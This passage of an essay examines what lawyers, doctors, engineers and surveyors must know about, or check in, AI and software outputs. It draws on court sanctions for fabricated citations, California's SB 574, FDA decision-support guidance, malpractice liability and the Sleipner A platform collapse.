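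On the point about trusted providers, the court cited an experiment by Varun Magesh and colleagues, published in 2025. In 2024 they put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. These tools search a library of real legal documents, then use a language model to write an answer from what they find. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* reports that the tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. The rate for GPT-4, a general model without such a library, was 43%.

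Those rates describe products as they stood in 2024, and the researchers did not test the drafting program Howe used, so he could not have used the rates to estimate how likely his own brief was to be wrong. But they do show that drawing on real documents had not eliminated false answers, which weakens the ABA committee's suggestion that a tool built for lawyers may need less checking. Howe could not have relied on the other half of that suggestion, because he had not used CoCounsel for an appeal before.

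He lost his fee for the appeal and was removed from the case. The court locked his briefs, ordered that a new lawyer be appointed and referred him to its chief judge to consider disciplinary proceedings. It also sent the opinion to the trial court and the Kentucky Bar Association. The judges did not fine him, and they gave him credit for his candour. Farris, who had done nothing wrong in the appeal, had to wait longer for a decision on his sentence.

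If Howe had been an expert on CoCounsel who knew its error rate, and had filed the same brief without checking it, the court would have had at least as much reason to remove him. Even if he had known nothing about the program, looking up all three sources would have shown him that the quotations were false, and he could have corrected them before the brief reached the judges.

Knowing how the tool fails matters mainly because it gives a lawyer a reason to check. Westlaw is best known as a library of real judgments, so a lawyer may assume that words in quotation marks were copied from one. Howe needed to know only that CoCounsel can make up a quotation, which a colleague could have told him in a sentence.

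### The English approach

The High Court in London reached a similar position in June 2025, in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, which it heard together with a second case. In *Ayinde*, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a homeless man's claim against a local council. She denied having used AI improperly, and the judges rejected her account. In the second case, a solicitor had relied on legal research that his client had done with AI tools. Of the 45 authorities put before the court, 18 did not exist.

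The judges said that freely available tools such as ChatGPT cannot do reliable legal research, and that anyone who uses them must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them professionally. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on research that somebody else did with AI, so a lawyer can breach it without using AI. The solicitor failed to check his client's citations. It would be odd to demand a "reasonable understanding" of a specific tool from a lawyer who had never used one.

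Ayinde ties the consequences to what the lawyer knew, and does so more clearly than the American cases do. Contempt of court, which can lead to prison, depends on the lawyer's state of mind. The judges thought the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but chose not to start any. They found that the solicitor's conduct did not meet it, because nothing showed that he knew the citations were false. They still referred both lawyers to their professional regulators, including the solicitor, whose ignorance did not excuse his failure to check the citations.

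### California's attempt to write a rule

Some courts have preferred to apply old rules to new mistakes. In 2024, the Fifth Circuit considered a rule requiring lawyers to certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text, but decided that existing rules were sufficient. California has tried to put the duty to check AI-generated text in writing, which has meant deciding exactly what a lawyer must check.

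In August 2025 the California Supreme Court asked the State Bar, which regulates the state's lawyers, to consider putting its AI guidance into the professional rules. The first draft came out in March 2026 and is described in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The State Bar issued a revised draft in June after public comments. Meanwhile, the legislature was working on Senate Bill 574, which the governor signed on 30 September. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), differs from both State Bar drafts.

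| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | SB 574 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional judgement | About any output | About all aspects of use, including inputs and outputs | Lawyers may not delegate the practice of law to generative AI |
| Checking outputs in general | Independently review and verify any output | No express duty to verify every output | Take reasonable steps to verify accuracy and correct errors |
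| Checking citations | Verify before submitting to a tribunal | Verify before citing to a tribunal, a client or another party | Personally verify every citation in a court filing |

Read literally, the March draft would have ended the sampling that the ABA committee allows. A lawyer with 400 lease summaries would have had to verify every one, because each is an output. The draft covered technology in general, so the duty could have extended to the results of an ordinary database search. Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) described the June revision as broadening the competence requirements. The revision covered what lawyers put into a tool and every other aspect of its use, but it narrowed the express duty to verify, which now applied only to citations. For everything else, the lawyer would have to judge how much checking the work needed.

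Comments on the June draft closed on 6 August 2026, but the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page listed the AI amendments again in early December, with a new deadline of 12 January 2027. The State Bar has said that any change to the rules needs the state Supreme Court's approval, so California still has no AI amendment to its professional rules.

The statute will apply first, from 1 January 2027. Its two levels of checking are close to the ABA committee's position. For a set of lease summaries, testing a sample might count as "reasonable steps", although no court has yet decided that. Testing a sample is not enough for citations in a court filing. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) quotes the law firm Holland & Knight, which points out that this duty covers every citation, whether it came from AI, a junior colleague or an earlier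 brief. A Californian lawyer may therefore rely on an expert's understanding of the tool, but cannot delegate the verification of citations to a paralegal.

Holland & Knight suggests that verifying a citation may mean confirming that the authority exists, that it is still good law and that it supports the point for which the lawyer cites it. Howe's brief would have passed the first check. But somebody had to read *Washington* and understand sentencing law to find out whether the decision helped Farris, and knowledge of AI helps very little with that.

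SB 574 does require lawyers to know something about the tool itself. They may not enter confidential information into a system unless access is restricted to them and to people they have authorised, who must also have a duty to protect the information. Lawyers therefore have to find out where their data goes, but knowing this would not tell them how often the tool's answers are wrong or help them spot a false quotation.

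Other American authorities are also adding AI to their rules and guidance. Colorado's Supreme Court approved amendments in January 2026, as Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) reports. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, has separate guidelines for competence in using AI tools and for verifying AI-assisted work. Separating them is sensible because a lawyer can satisfy either duty while neglecting the other.

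### What courts punish

Charlotin's database gives some idea of how often courts face this problem. It collects decisions in which a court found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on false AI-generated material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. According to Vaquill, it listed 2,184 decisions worldwide on 12 October 2026, including 1,492 American ones. Five months earlier, the worldwide total was 1,455.

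Vaquill counted 885 American entries that involved only people representing themselves and 587 that involved a lawyer. The lawyer entries rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI over the same period, so we cannot tell from these figures whether lawyers are becoming more careless or simply using AI more. The database also includes warnings, and only 116 of the 587 lawyer entries record a professional sanction.

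The entries also help show what courts care about. In 466 of the 587, or about four in five, the database marks the AI tool as only implied or unidentified. A court that does not know which tool a lawyer used cannot easily decide that the lawyer lacked a reasonable understanding of it, but it can decide that a quotation is false by opening the case. Courts also penalise people who represent themselves, although such litigants owe no professional duty of competence. Elrod cites a Mississippi litigant who had to pay the costs his fabricated citations caused the other side.

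Judging by what they punish, courts are enforcing a duty to check the result. In Mata, Fletcher, Farris and Ayinde, false material reached a judge because no lawyer had compared it with the sources. Judges now assume that every lawyer knows AI can invent authorities, so not knowing is no excuse. No court in these cases penalised a lawyer for failing to understand how the system worked or to follow its reasons.

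This pattern may partly reflect which mistakes get discovered. Opposing lawyers have good reason to look up a citation, and doing so takes minutes. They don't read a private summary of 400 leases, so an error there may surface only years later, in a negligence claim. Because the lawyer could not have checked everything, the court would have to decide whether checking a sample was reasonable. The outcome could then depend on what the lawyer knew about the tool's reliability.

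## What medical rules ask of doctors

A doctor whose software puts a patient's risk of a stroke at 30% can't check that figure the way a lawyer can check a citation by opening the case, and the truth may not be known for years. Medical rules therefore put more emphasis on whether doctors can judge the grounds for a recommendation, which is closer to following a system's reasons than anything the courts have required of lawyers.

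### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. In December 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026), sets out the four conditions for exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. Finally, its purpose must include enabling that professional to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation when deciding about a patient.

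Software that fails a condition is still legal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device. In effect, Congress let the doctor's own review replace the agency's. But the condition concerns what the maker intends the software to make possible, so it does not require doctors to carry out that review, and a doctor who never opens the explanation breaks no FDA rule.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current but non-binding interpretation, recommends that makers state what the software is for, which professionals and patients it is meant for, and what data it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, including the general method, the data (so that doctors can judge whether the patients resemble their own) and the results of clinical validation. The software should present relevant facts about the patient with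 each output and flag missing or corrupted data.

Most of this information concerns reliability, and the maker of an opaque model can supply it. The FDA names machine learning among the methods a maker might describe. The word "basis" is harder to satisfy, because validation results show how often the recommendations are right but not why a particular patient received a particular one. The agency adds that doctors can understand the basis more easily if they see how the software's logic applied to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. The maker of an opaque model usually can't show them such logic.

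The agency's worked examples all involve material that a doctor could read. In one, the software lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease, identifies the guidelines behind the list and describes how the patient meets their criteria. In another, it ranks chemotherapy drugs by their results in clinical studies, supplies the full reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. With enough time, a doctor could reach either list from the same documents. If an opaque model produced the kidney list from patterns in old patient records, the doctor would have no such documents. The model's maker could also have it cite a guideline for the doctor to review. A guideline that supports the treatment is a good check on the result, but it may not be what led the model to its answer.

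Even well-explained software can fail the test. AI that reads scans is always a device, because it analyses images. The FDA also treats software for urgent decisions as a device. Doctors who have to act quickly are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, even if they could understand it, and are more prone to automation bias. A program that estimates someone's long-term risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test may escape regulation, but one that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours does not.

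The 2026 guidance replaced a 2022 version that had drawn criticism, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes. Under the new version, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency previously treated urgency mainly as a matter of whether software "supports" a professional. According to the National Law Review, it now considers urgency and the level of automation when deciding whether a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation. The revision relaxed the rule on how many options software must offer but kept the requirement of independent review.

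### Information from vendors

Doctors can review only what makers disclose, and for now a second federal rule requires some makers to disclose a lot. Since January 2025, vendors whose certified health record software includes a predictive tool have had to give users 31 pieces of information about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including who built the tool, who paid for it, its known risks, its training data and how well it performs. Vendors must also describe uses the tool is unsuitable for, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). A letter from the California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures to a nutrition label.

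The label requirement ends on 28 December 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule from the federal office that oversees health record software, removes it to reduce the burden on developers. The office had proposed dropping 34 of its 60 certification criteria. It dropped only 14, as Vaidya reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026), but it still removed the label requirement. Vendors will also no longer have to meet the federal requirements on managing the risks of these tools, as Pennic explains in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026).

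The office argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels while caring for patients, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal anti-discrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic accepts the first point but replies that the labels' real readers were the hospital staff who buy software and monitor its safety. This is a good reply, because a doctor on a night shift can rely on a colleague's reading of the label, much as a law partner can rely on her firm's technology specialist.

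A tool is exempt from FDA review only if doctors can review the basis for its recommendations, so the essay goes too far when it concludes that the anti-discrimination rule is now the only federal requirement for such tools. But the FDA does not check exempt tools before they go on sale, so hospitals will have to ask vendors for the information, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to write all 31 items into their purchase contracts. If a hospital never asks, its doctors will have a better excuse for not knowing a tool's limits, but the hospital will have a worse one. The change also matters for makers, because American courts often hold that a maker has done enough if it warned the doctor.

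### The anti-discrimination rule

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* forbids federally funded health programmes from discriminating through such tools on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. These programmes must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure these characteristics, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination. The section belongs to a wider 2024 rule, and a federal court has struck down the parts of that rule that extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity, as IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026) explains. The other provisions remain in force, according to PRIA's *Court Strips Gender Identity Rules From 2024 Health Nondiscrimination Rule*.

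To comply, a hospital has to know a tool's inputs, which reveal a lot when the tool is a simple formula. For years, a standard formula for kidney function gave Black patients a higher score than other patients with the same blood test result, which could delay their referral for a transplant. Anyone who read the formula could see the term for race. A hospital can also list the inputs of an opaque model, but the list will not show whether the model uses home addresses as a stand-in for race. To find out, the hospital must compare the model's errors across groups of patients. The duty to identify inputs does not expressly require this comparison, even though the general ban covers discrimination that only the comparison would reveal.

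Certification rules have required vendors of certified software to state on a tool's label whether it uses particular demographic data. From 28 December, the rules will no longer require vendors to disclose this, but hospitals will still have to make reasonable efforts to find out.

### What medical boards expect

State medical boards license and discipline American doctors. In April 2024 their national body, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), adopted a statement on AI, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. In it, the FSMB asks more of the individual user than the AI Act or the lawyers' rules do. It says doctors should know about a tool's design, training data and outputs so that they can assess reliability and detect bias. If a doctor can learn more about reliability from a table of error rates than from a description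 of the network, the table serves that purpose better.

The FSMB also expects a doctor who follows an AI recommendation to be able to explain why, and one who departs from it to record the reason. Following a recommendation without being able to explain why may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. In this respect a board can be stricter than a court, because a malpractice claim requires an injury.

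The FSMB does not want boards to ban AI systems that are too complex for humans to understand, and it does not expect doctors to explain every step. It still expects them to give a "reasonable interpretation of how the AI arrived at a particular output" and to explain why following or ignoring that output met the standard of care.

Requiring doctors to explain why a system produced its output is hard to defend, because if nobody can follow how the system works, the doctor can only guess. She might say that the software flagged her patient because of a rising heart rate, when it was responding to a blood test that a worried nurse had ordered overnight. Her explanation would sound reasonable, and a board could not test it. Some philosophers would still insist on reasons, because they think a patient is owed a decision that someone can explain. But the doctor can justify her decision without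 guessing by describing the patient's symptoms, the tool's record with similar patients and the risks of waiting, just as she could justify prescribing a drug whose mechanism nobody knows.

The FSMB says the doctor is "ultimately responsible" for the outcome and should be "accountable for any harms that occur". Read literally, this has the same problem as the ABA committee's "fully responsible", but the rest of the statement supports a milder reading because it ties accountability to the tool's risk and repeatedly refers to the standard of care. *Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial in the Journal of Medical Regulation, leaves more room for shared responsibility. It expects boards to investigate the data, the program and the doctor's part in the error before deciding who is responsible.

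The FSMB's statement is guidance, and each board makes its own policy. The New Mexico Medical Board (2025), for example, says it will "continue to hold licensees responsible" for the care they provide. The FSMB has since set up a workgroup on tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct supervision by a doctor. With these tools, there may be no doctor who saw the output and could give a rationale for it.

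Britain's regulator, the General Medical Council, relies on a general code, *Good medical practice*, in force since January 2024. The code requires doctors to be competent in all aspects of their work and to recognise the limits of their competence. They may prescribe a treatment only if they know enough about the patient's health and are satisfied that it will meet the patient's needs, and they must base treatment on the best available evidence. A doctor using an opaque tool could meet these requirements by knowing how it performed in good trials and examining the patient properly. The code therefore suits opaque systems better than the FSMB's demand for an interpretation does, but it gives doctors less guidance on what to find out about a tool.

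### Malpractice and the standard of care

A patient who sues for malpractice must generally show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the law professors Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen applied this rule to AI advice. They distinguished eight cases by whether the AI recommends standard care, whether its recommendation is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it. The cases would probably turn out as follows.

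| The AI's advice | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, and right | No injury, no liability | **Injury and liability** |
| Standard care, but wrong | Injury, no liability | No injury, no liability |
| Non-standard care, and right | No injury, no liability | Injury, no liability |
| Non-standard care, but wrong | **Injury and liability** | No injury, no liability |

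Only two of the eight combinations create liability, and in both the doctor departs from standard care and the patient is harmed as a result. For example, standard care after a hip replacement might be a month of blood thinners, but the software advises stopping after a week because it predicts a dangerous bleed. If the doctor follows this advice and the patient develops a clot, the doctor may be liable. If the doctor ignores it and the patient bleeds, the doctor is probably not liable, even though the software was right.

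The doctor's understanding of the software does not affect this result. To avoid the two liability cells, a doctor only needs to know what standard care is and provide it. Price, Gerke and Cohen concluded that the law encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes much of AI's potential to improve care.

The grid changes if using AI becomes part of the standard of care. At first, the standard might only require doctors to consult a tool, and a doctor who never did could be liable for missing what it would have found. Later, careful doctors might normally follow a well-tested tool even when it departs from older practice. The bottom two rows of the grid would then resemble the top two. The doctor who kept prescribing blood thinners could be liable for the bleed, and the doctor who stopped them could have a defence if a clot formed. A court would have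 to decide whether a careful doctor would have distrusted the tool for this patient, which would depend on knowing where the tool goes wrong.

Jurors may already give some weight to AI advice when judging doctors. In an experiment published in 2021 by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, 2,000 American adults each read about a doctor who accepted or rejected AI advice and whose patient was then harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice. When it had recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection, although under the grid it should have.

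### Radiologists who disagreed with an AI

The grid is less useful for reading scans, where there is often no standard treatment and the dispute is about what a competent radiologist would have seen. In an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 American adults a short account of a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. They randomly varied what participants learned about AI and kept the rest of the account the same. Participants then judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

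| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Far fewer participants supported a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had found than one who had used no AI. A radiologist whose AI also missed the bleed did little better than one who had used no AI, and the difference was small enough to be chance. Participants may have been fair to judge the radiologist more harshly when the AI found the bleed, because that is some evidence that a careful person could have seen it. But they also knew that the AI had turned out to be right, which the radiologist could not know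 when deciding.

Telling participants the AI's error rates helped the radiologist considerably in the bleed case. In the cancer case the effect was smaller, and it too could have been chance. The false alarm figure is easy to misread as a reason to ignore the alarm. If half of an AI's alarms are false, a radiologist who hasn't yet looked at the scan should still think a flagged patient has a 50% chance of having a bleed. The figure may have helped because participants who were told nothing assumed that the AI was almost always right.

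These participants read a few paragraphs and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate. If the results do carry over to trials, they give radiologists a legal reason to report whatever the AI flags, even when they think it is wrong. A radiologist who disagrees with the AI could reduce the legal risk by knowing the tool's error rates and recording why the alarm looked false.

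### Overruling a more accurate system

A study that Microsoft published in Science in October 2026 makes it harder to assume that doctors can judge an AI's advice. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time.

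Such a physician should rarely overrule such a system. If the two make their mistakes independently, then in 100 of the hard cases both are right in about 30, only the system in about 53, only the physician in about 6, and neither in about 11. A physician who always follows the system gets 83 cases right, while one who always trusts their own judgement gets 36. Even overruling the system only in the 6 cases where the physician alone is right would raise the total to just 89.

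Disagreement alone is therefore a bad reason to overrule the system. The physician needs some sign that the system is wrong this time. That sign must be about nine times as common in the 6 cases where only the physician is right as in the 53 where only the system is right. Otherwise, acting on it will lose more correct diagnoses than it gains. These figures assume that the physician's errors are independent of the system's. Even if the physician were right in all 17 cases that the system got wrong, the sign would still have to be almost four times as common in those cases as in the cases where only the system was right. If the same cases are hard for both, which seems likelier, the ratio rises above nine.

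The most promising signs that a doctor should distrust a system's conclusion concern the information the system was given. A doctor may know that a laboratory mixed up two blood samples, or that a patient has not been taking the tablets listed in the record. The doctor can then distrust the conclusion without being the better diagnostician, because the system relied on false information. This is a strong argument for the FDA's recommendation that makers identify the inputs and point out missing data. A doctor who knows which patients the makers tested the system on can also notice that this patient is pregnant and that none of the others were. Neither a lecture on neural networks nor the system's overall accuracy would provide such a sign, since an accuracy of 83% is a reason to trust the system in every case.

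Microsoft's simulation probably understates this advantage, because a physician working from a case file cannot notice things at the bedside that the file leaves out. The physicians were also generalists facing very hard cases, where they are weakest. On more typical emergency cases the gap was smaller, 80% against 47%, but under the same independence assumption the sign would still have to be four to five times as common.

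Doctors can also do something other than obey or overrule the system. If it diagnoses a rare cancer and the doctor doubts it, the doctor can order a biopsy to check, which does not require being good at guessing rare cancers. Postponing a dangerous treatment for a day to run a test can be sensible even when the system is probably right. To make these decisions, the doctor has to understand how much harm each kind of mistake would do and how long the patient can wait, both of which medical training covers.

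The FDA's exemption is for software that doctors do not primarily rely on, but by Microsoft's figures, relying primarily on a system this accurate would usually be best for the patient. It makes more sense for the FDA to test such a system as a device than to assume that each doctor can review its reasoning and correct it.

Doctors would still need to learn where the system fails. One doctor sees too few disagreements with it to find a pattern, but hospitals could pool them. Nonalgorithmic describes records from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Human clinicians then reviewed the cases and raised the figure to 84%, reversing more than half of the AI's refusals. This does not prove that the reviewers were right each time. To find out who was right about diagnoses, a hospital would have to record each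 disagreement and what later happened to the patient.

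## What engineering rules ask, and the case for checking results

Engineers relied on computers for dangerous work decades before lawyers and doctors had chatbots, and their rules concern the design much more than the software. In the United States, licensed engineers put a seal on finished plans. They may seal only work over which they had "responsible charge", and they are then responsible for it as if they had made it themselves, whatever software produced it.

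### Responsible charge

Each state's licensing board sets its own rules, but it can adopt model texts such as the *Model Rules* (2022) from NCEES, the boards' national council. The council's model law defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision of engineering work. *Responsible Charge* (2017), from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), adds that the engineer takes an active part from conception to completion. The Alabama Administrative Code's definition also includes legal responsibility for the work.

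Some states specify what engineers must know. North Carolina's licensing board says engineers need "full professional knowledge of and control over" the work they seal (NCBELS, 2024). The state's transport department adds in its ethics slides that engineers must know the limitations and special requirements of the work and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions (NCDOT, 2026).

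All of this knowledge is about the bridge or the drain rather than the software. Florida's rule, as printed in the Florida Administrative Register, comes a little closer to requiring knowledge of the software, because engineers must personally know the technical abilities of the people doing the work. If a board treated an AI drafting program like a junior colleague, the engineer would need to know how reliable the program was. But the Texas board, TBPELS, regards AI software as a tool that engineers may use.

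### The engineer who checked the report but not the plans

The Board of Ethical Review at NSPE gives opinions on how NSPE's code of ethics applies to particular situations. In NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, the board discusses Case 24-2, in which an environmental engineer has to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and design changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to review this engineer's drafts has retired. The engineer uses AI software to produce a first draft of both, despite having no experience with it.

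The engineer checks the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied wording, but gives the plans only a cursory review. The client then finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and omit safety features that local regulations require.

The board accepted the use of AI for both documents. It held that the engineer had kept the report under their direction and control by checking it carefully. It still criticised the engineer for uploading the client's private information without permission and for leaving out technical citations. For the plans, it found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge. The engineer was equally new to both programs, so unfamiliarity with the software was not the deciding factor.

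An older opinion, Case 98-3, also puts knowledge of the work first. An engineer received an advertisement for a CD-ROM that promised to make designing any construction project, even a highway, as easy as clicking a mouse. The engineer bought it and began offering to design facilities despite having no experience of such work. The board found this unethical. The engineer had no experience with the software either, but even understanding it perfectly would not have taught the engineer how to design a building.

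In the AI case, the board asked for more than checking. It cited NSPE's view that an engineer who reviews drawings someone else has prepared, without being involved in the design, is not in responsible charge. Read strictly, this would stop an engineer from sealing AI-generated plans however well they had checked them. It is also hard to reconcile with the board's approval of the report, which the AI drafted and the engineer then reviewed.

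The board's comparison of AI with an intern suggests a way to reconcile the two. An engineer who gives an intern a problem sets the constraints in advance, challenges the intern's proposal and accepts it only after understanding it. An engineer who has worked out beforehand what the plans must contain is more likely to notice that a safety feature is missing. That is the best reason for requiring involvement, but an engineer could get much of this protection by listing the requirements before opening the AI's plans.

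### What surveyors must know

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), whose members value property and inspect buildings, does require knowledge of the tool. Its first global standard on AI has applied to all members since 9 March 2026, as RICS confirms. Pullinger and Rowlands (2025), in *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice*, set out the minimum. Members who use AI to deliver surveying services need a basic understanding of:

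- what kinds of AI system there are, roughly how they work, where their limits lie and how they tend to fail
- the risk that AI systems will produce wrong outputs
- the inherent risk of bias
- how AI systems use data, and the risks this creates

Knowing roughly how a system works requires a little understanding of its mechanism. The other requirements mostly concern the reliability of AI in general. To learn about a particular product, the firm must ask the supplier in writing about matters such as the accuracy and diversity of the training data. If the supplier doesn't answer, the firm must record the missing information as a risk.

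When an output could materially affect the service, the surveyor or firm must decide whether it is reliable enough for its purpose and record that decision in writing. The record must include any assumptions, each concern about reliability, and whether anything could lessen that concern. A named surveyor accepts responsibility for using the output. This record would help a surveyor explain a decision later. But the standard does not expressly require an independent check, so a surveyor could carefully document the limits of a valuation model without comparing its figure with recent sales of similar houses.

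Firms that produce outputs in bulk don't have to examine each one, but they must examine random samples at regular intervals. They also "remain accountable for each output", which is similar to the ABA committee's position on lawyers. A sample with no errors is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem. If 6% of a firm's automated valuations were wrong, a random sample of 50 would still contain no errors about one time in 22.

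An engineer can be in responsible charge of a design while knowing almost nothing about AI. But a surveyor who recalculated every figure by hand would still breach the RICS standard if they could not name one way in which AI systems fail.

### The case for relying on checks

That surveyor has a reasonable complaint. Wrong valuations harm clients, but a surveyor's ignorance of AI harms nobody if the valuation is right. If it is wrong, recalculating it should reveal the mistake. On this view, users don't need to understand a tool at all if they can confirm its result another way.

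Checks also show whether a particular result is right, which knowledge of the tool cannot do. An engineer who knows that a program gets 95% of beams right still does not know whether this beam is among the other 5%. The engineer can find out by checking the beam, and the same check works on next year's version of the program or on a system that no human can understand.

Checking can be much easier than doing the work. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,633, but only a few seconds to confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633. The check is the same whether the numbers came from a mathematician, a neural network or a lucky guess.

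The view is also fair to users, because it asks them to use what their profession has already taught them. It fits the epistemic condition well too. An engineer who has checked a design knows what they are approving, and one who skips an available check before approving it has failed to do something they could have done. In both cases, we can judge their responsibility without deciding whether they should have studied machine learning.

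Even an imperfect check can help a great deal. Suppose a program gets one design in 20 wrong and a check misses one wrong design in 20. Only one design in 400 would be wrong and still pass. But this assumes that the check's misses are unrelated to the program's mistakes. If the check tends to fail on the same designs as the program, the figure could be close to one in 20, as if nobody had checked.

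### Sleipner A

The loss of a Norwegian gas platform shows how valuable a simple check can be, and how a check can fail if it depends on the software. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) describes the platform, Sleipner A, whose concrete base was 110 metres high and made of 24 hollow cells. The small triangular gaps where the cells met, called tricells, were open at the top, so seawater filled them and pressed on their walls. On 23 August 1991, workers were lowering the base into a fjord to prepare for fitting the deck when a tricell wall gave way. The base sank within 18 minutes and imploded. Nobody was injured, but the total loss was about $700 million.

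The designers had used finite-element analysis, in which software divides a structure into small blocks and estimates the forces in each. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *STATOIL CITES DESIGN ERRORS IN SLEIPNER STRUCTURE LOSS* (1991), which reports on the operator's own investigation, the model had 23,000 blocks and, in the area that failed, gave shear forces only 53% of the correct values. Shear forces push one part of a wall past the next, and engineers often add steel bars called stirrups to resist them. The tricell wall had no stirrups where it broke, partly because the computed forces were so low.

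The blocks around the tricells were too large and too skewed to give accurate forces. *The Loss of the Sleipner A Platform* (Barry, 2013) adds that the program returned one stress value for each block, and that the analysts estimated the stress at the end of the wall by extending a curve through these values when they should have used a straight line.

A trained engineer could have found the right shear force in minutes without the software. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a teaching exercise from an association for engineering simulation, treats the wall as a beam with water pressing evenly along it. Because the wall is symmetrical, each end must carry half the load. For a horizontal strip of wall one metre high, with water pressure *p* and span *L*, the shear force *V* at each end is:

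*V* = *pL* / 2

The figures in the exercise imply a span of five metres. The real wall failed under about 65 metres of water. At that pressure, the water pushes on the strip with the weight of about 330 tonnes, so each end has to carry about 165 tonnes. An analysis that gave only 53% of that would put the load at less than 90 tonnes. An engineer who compared the two numbers would see that something was badly wrong, even without knowing anything about skewed blocks.

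The bending in the wall and the compression along it are harder to find. They depend on how far the corners give way, so a hand calculation can only approximate them. In the exercise, the hand calculation gives a bending figure about 14% higher than a detailed computer model does, which errs on the safe side, and a compression figure about 10% too low. NAFEMS considers all of these figures adequate for designing the tricell. An approximate check can therefore catch an error of 47%, but it would miss one of 5%.

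The designers did make manual checks, but Collins and colleagues explain that the software picked out the critical locations for them to check. It had calculated too little shear at the ends of the tricell walls, so it did not mark them as critical. The engineers may have done their arithmetic perfectly, but the software's error determined which locations they checked. Their expensive quality assurance procedures did not catch the error either.

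Checking the load might not have saved the platform, because the designers had also overestimated the wall's strength. The wall had to withstand 105 metres of water to be safe, and the formula in the Norwegian concrete code predicted that it would fail only at 120. An engineer who calculated the right load and then trusted the code might still have approved the wall. The operator's investigators also concluded that calculating the forces correctly would not have been enough to produce a correct design, because the joint between the walls needed its own analysis.

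Engineers can also check a result with different software. After the accident, Collins and Vecchio analysed the wall with a program based on laboratory tests of reinforced concrete, and it predicted failure at 62 metres. For the replacement platform, though, the engineers designed the whole structure by hand, using methods from the slide-rule era, because finding the flaws in the design software would have taken too long. They had finished the design, and the builders had finished most of the structure, before new computer results were ready. The engineers did not need to know exactly what was wrong with the software to produce a sound design.

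Better knowledge of the tool could also have prevented the error. Engineers knew that skewed blocks give poor results, and someone who remembered this could have looked closely at the tricells and found reason to distrust the shear force. Finding the correct force would still have required a better model or the hand calculation.

### Proofs that a machine can check

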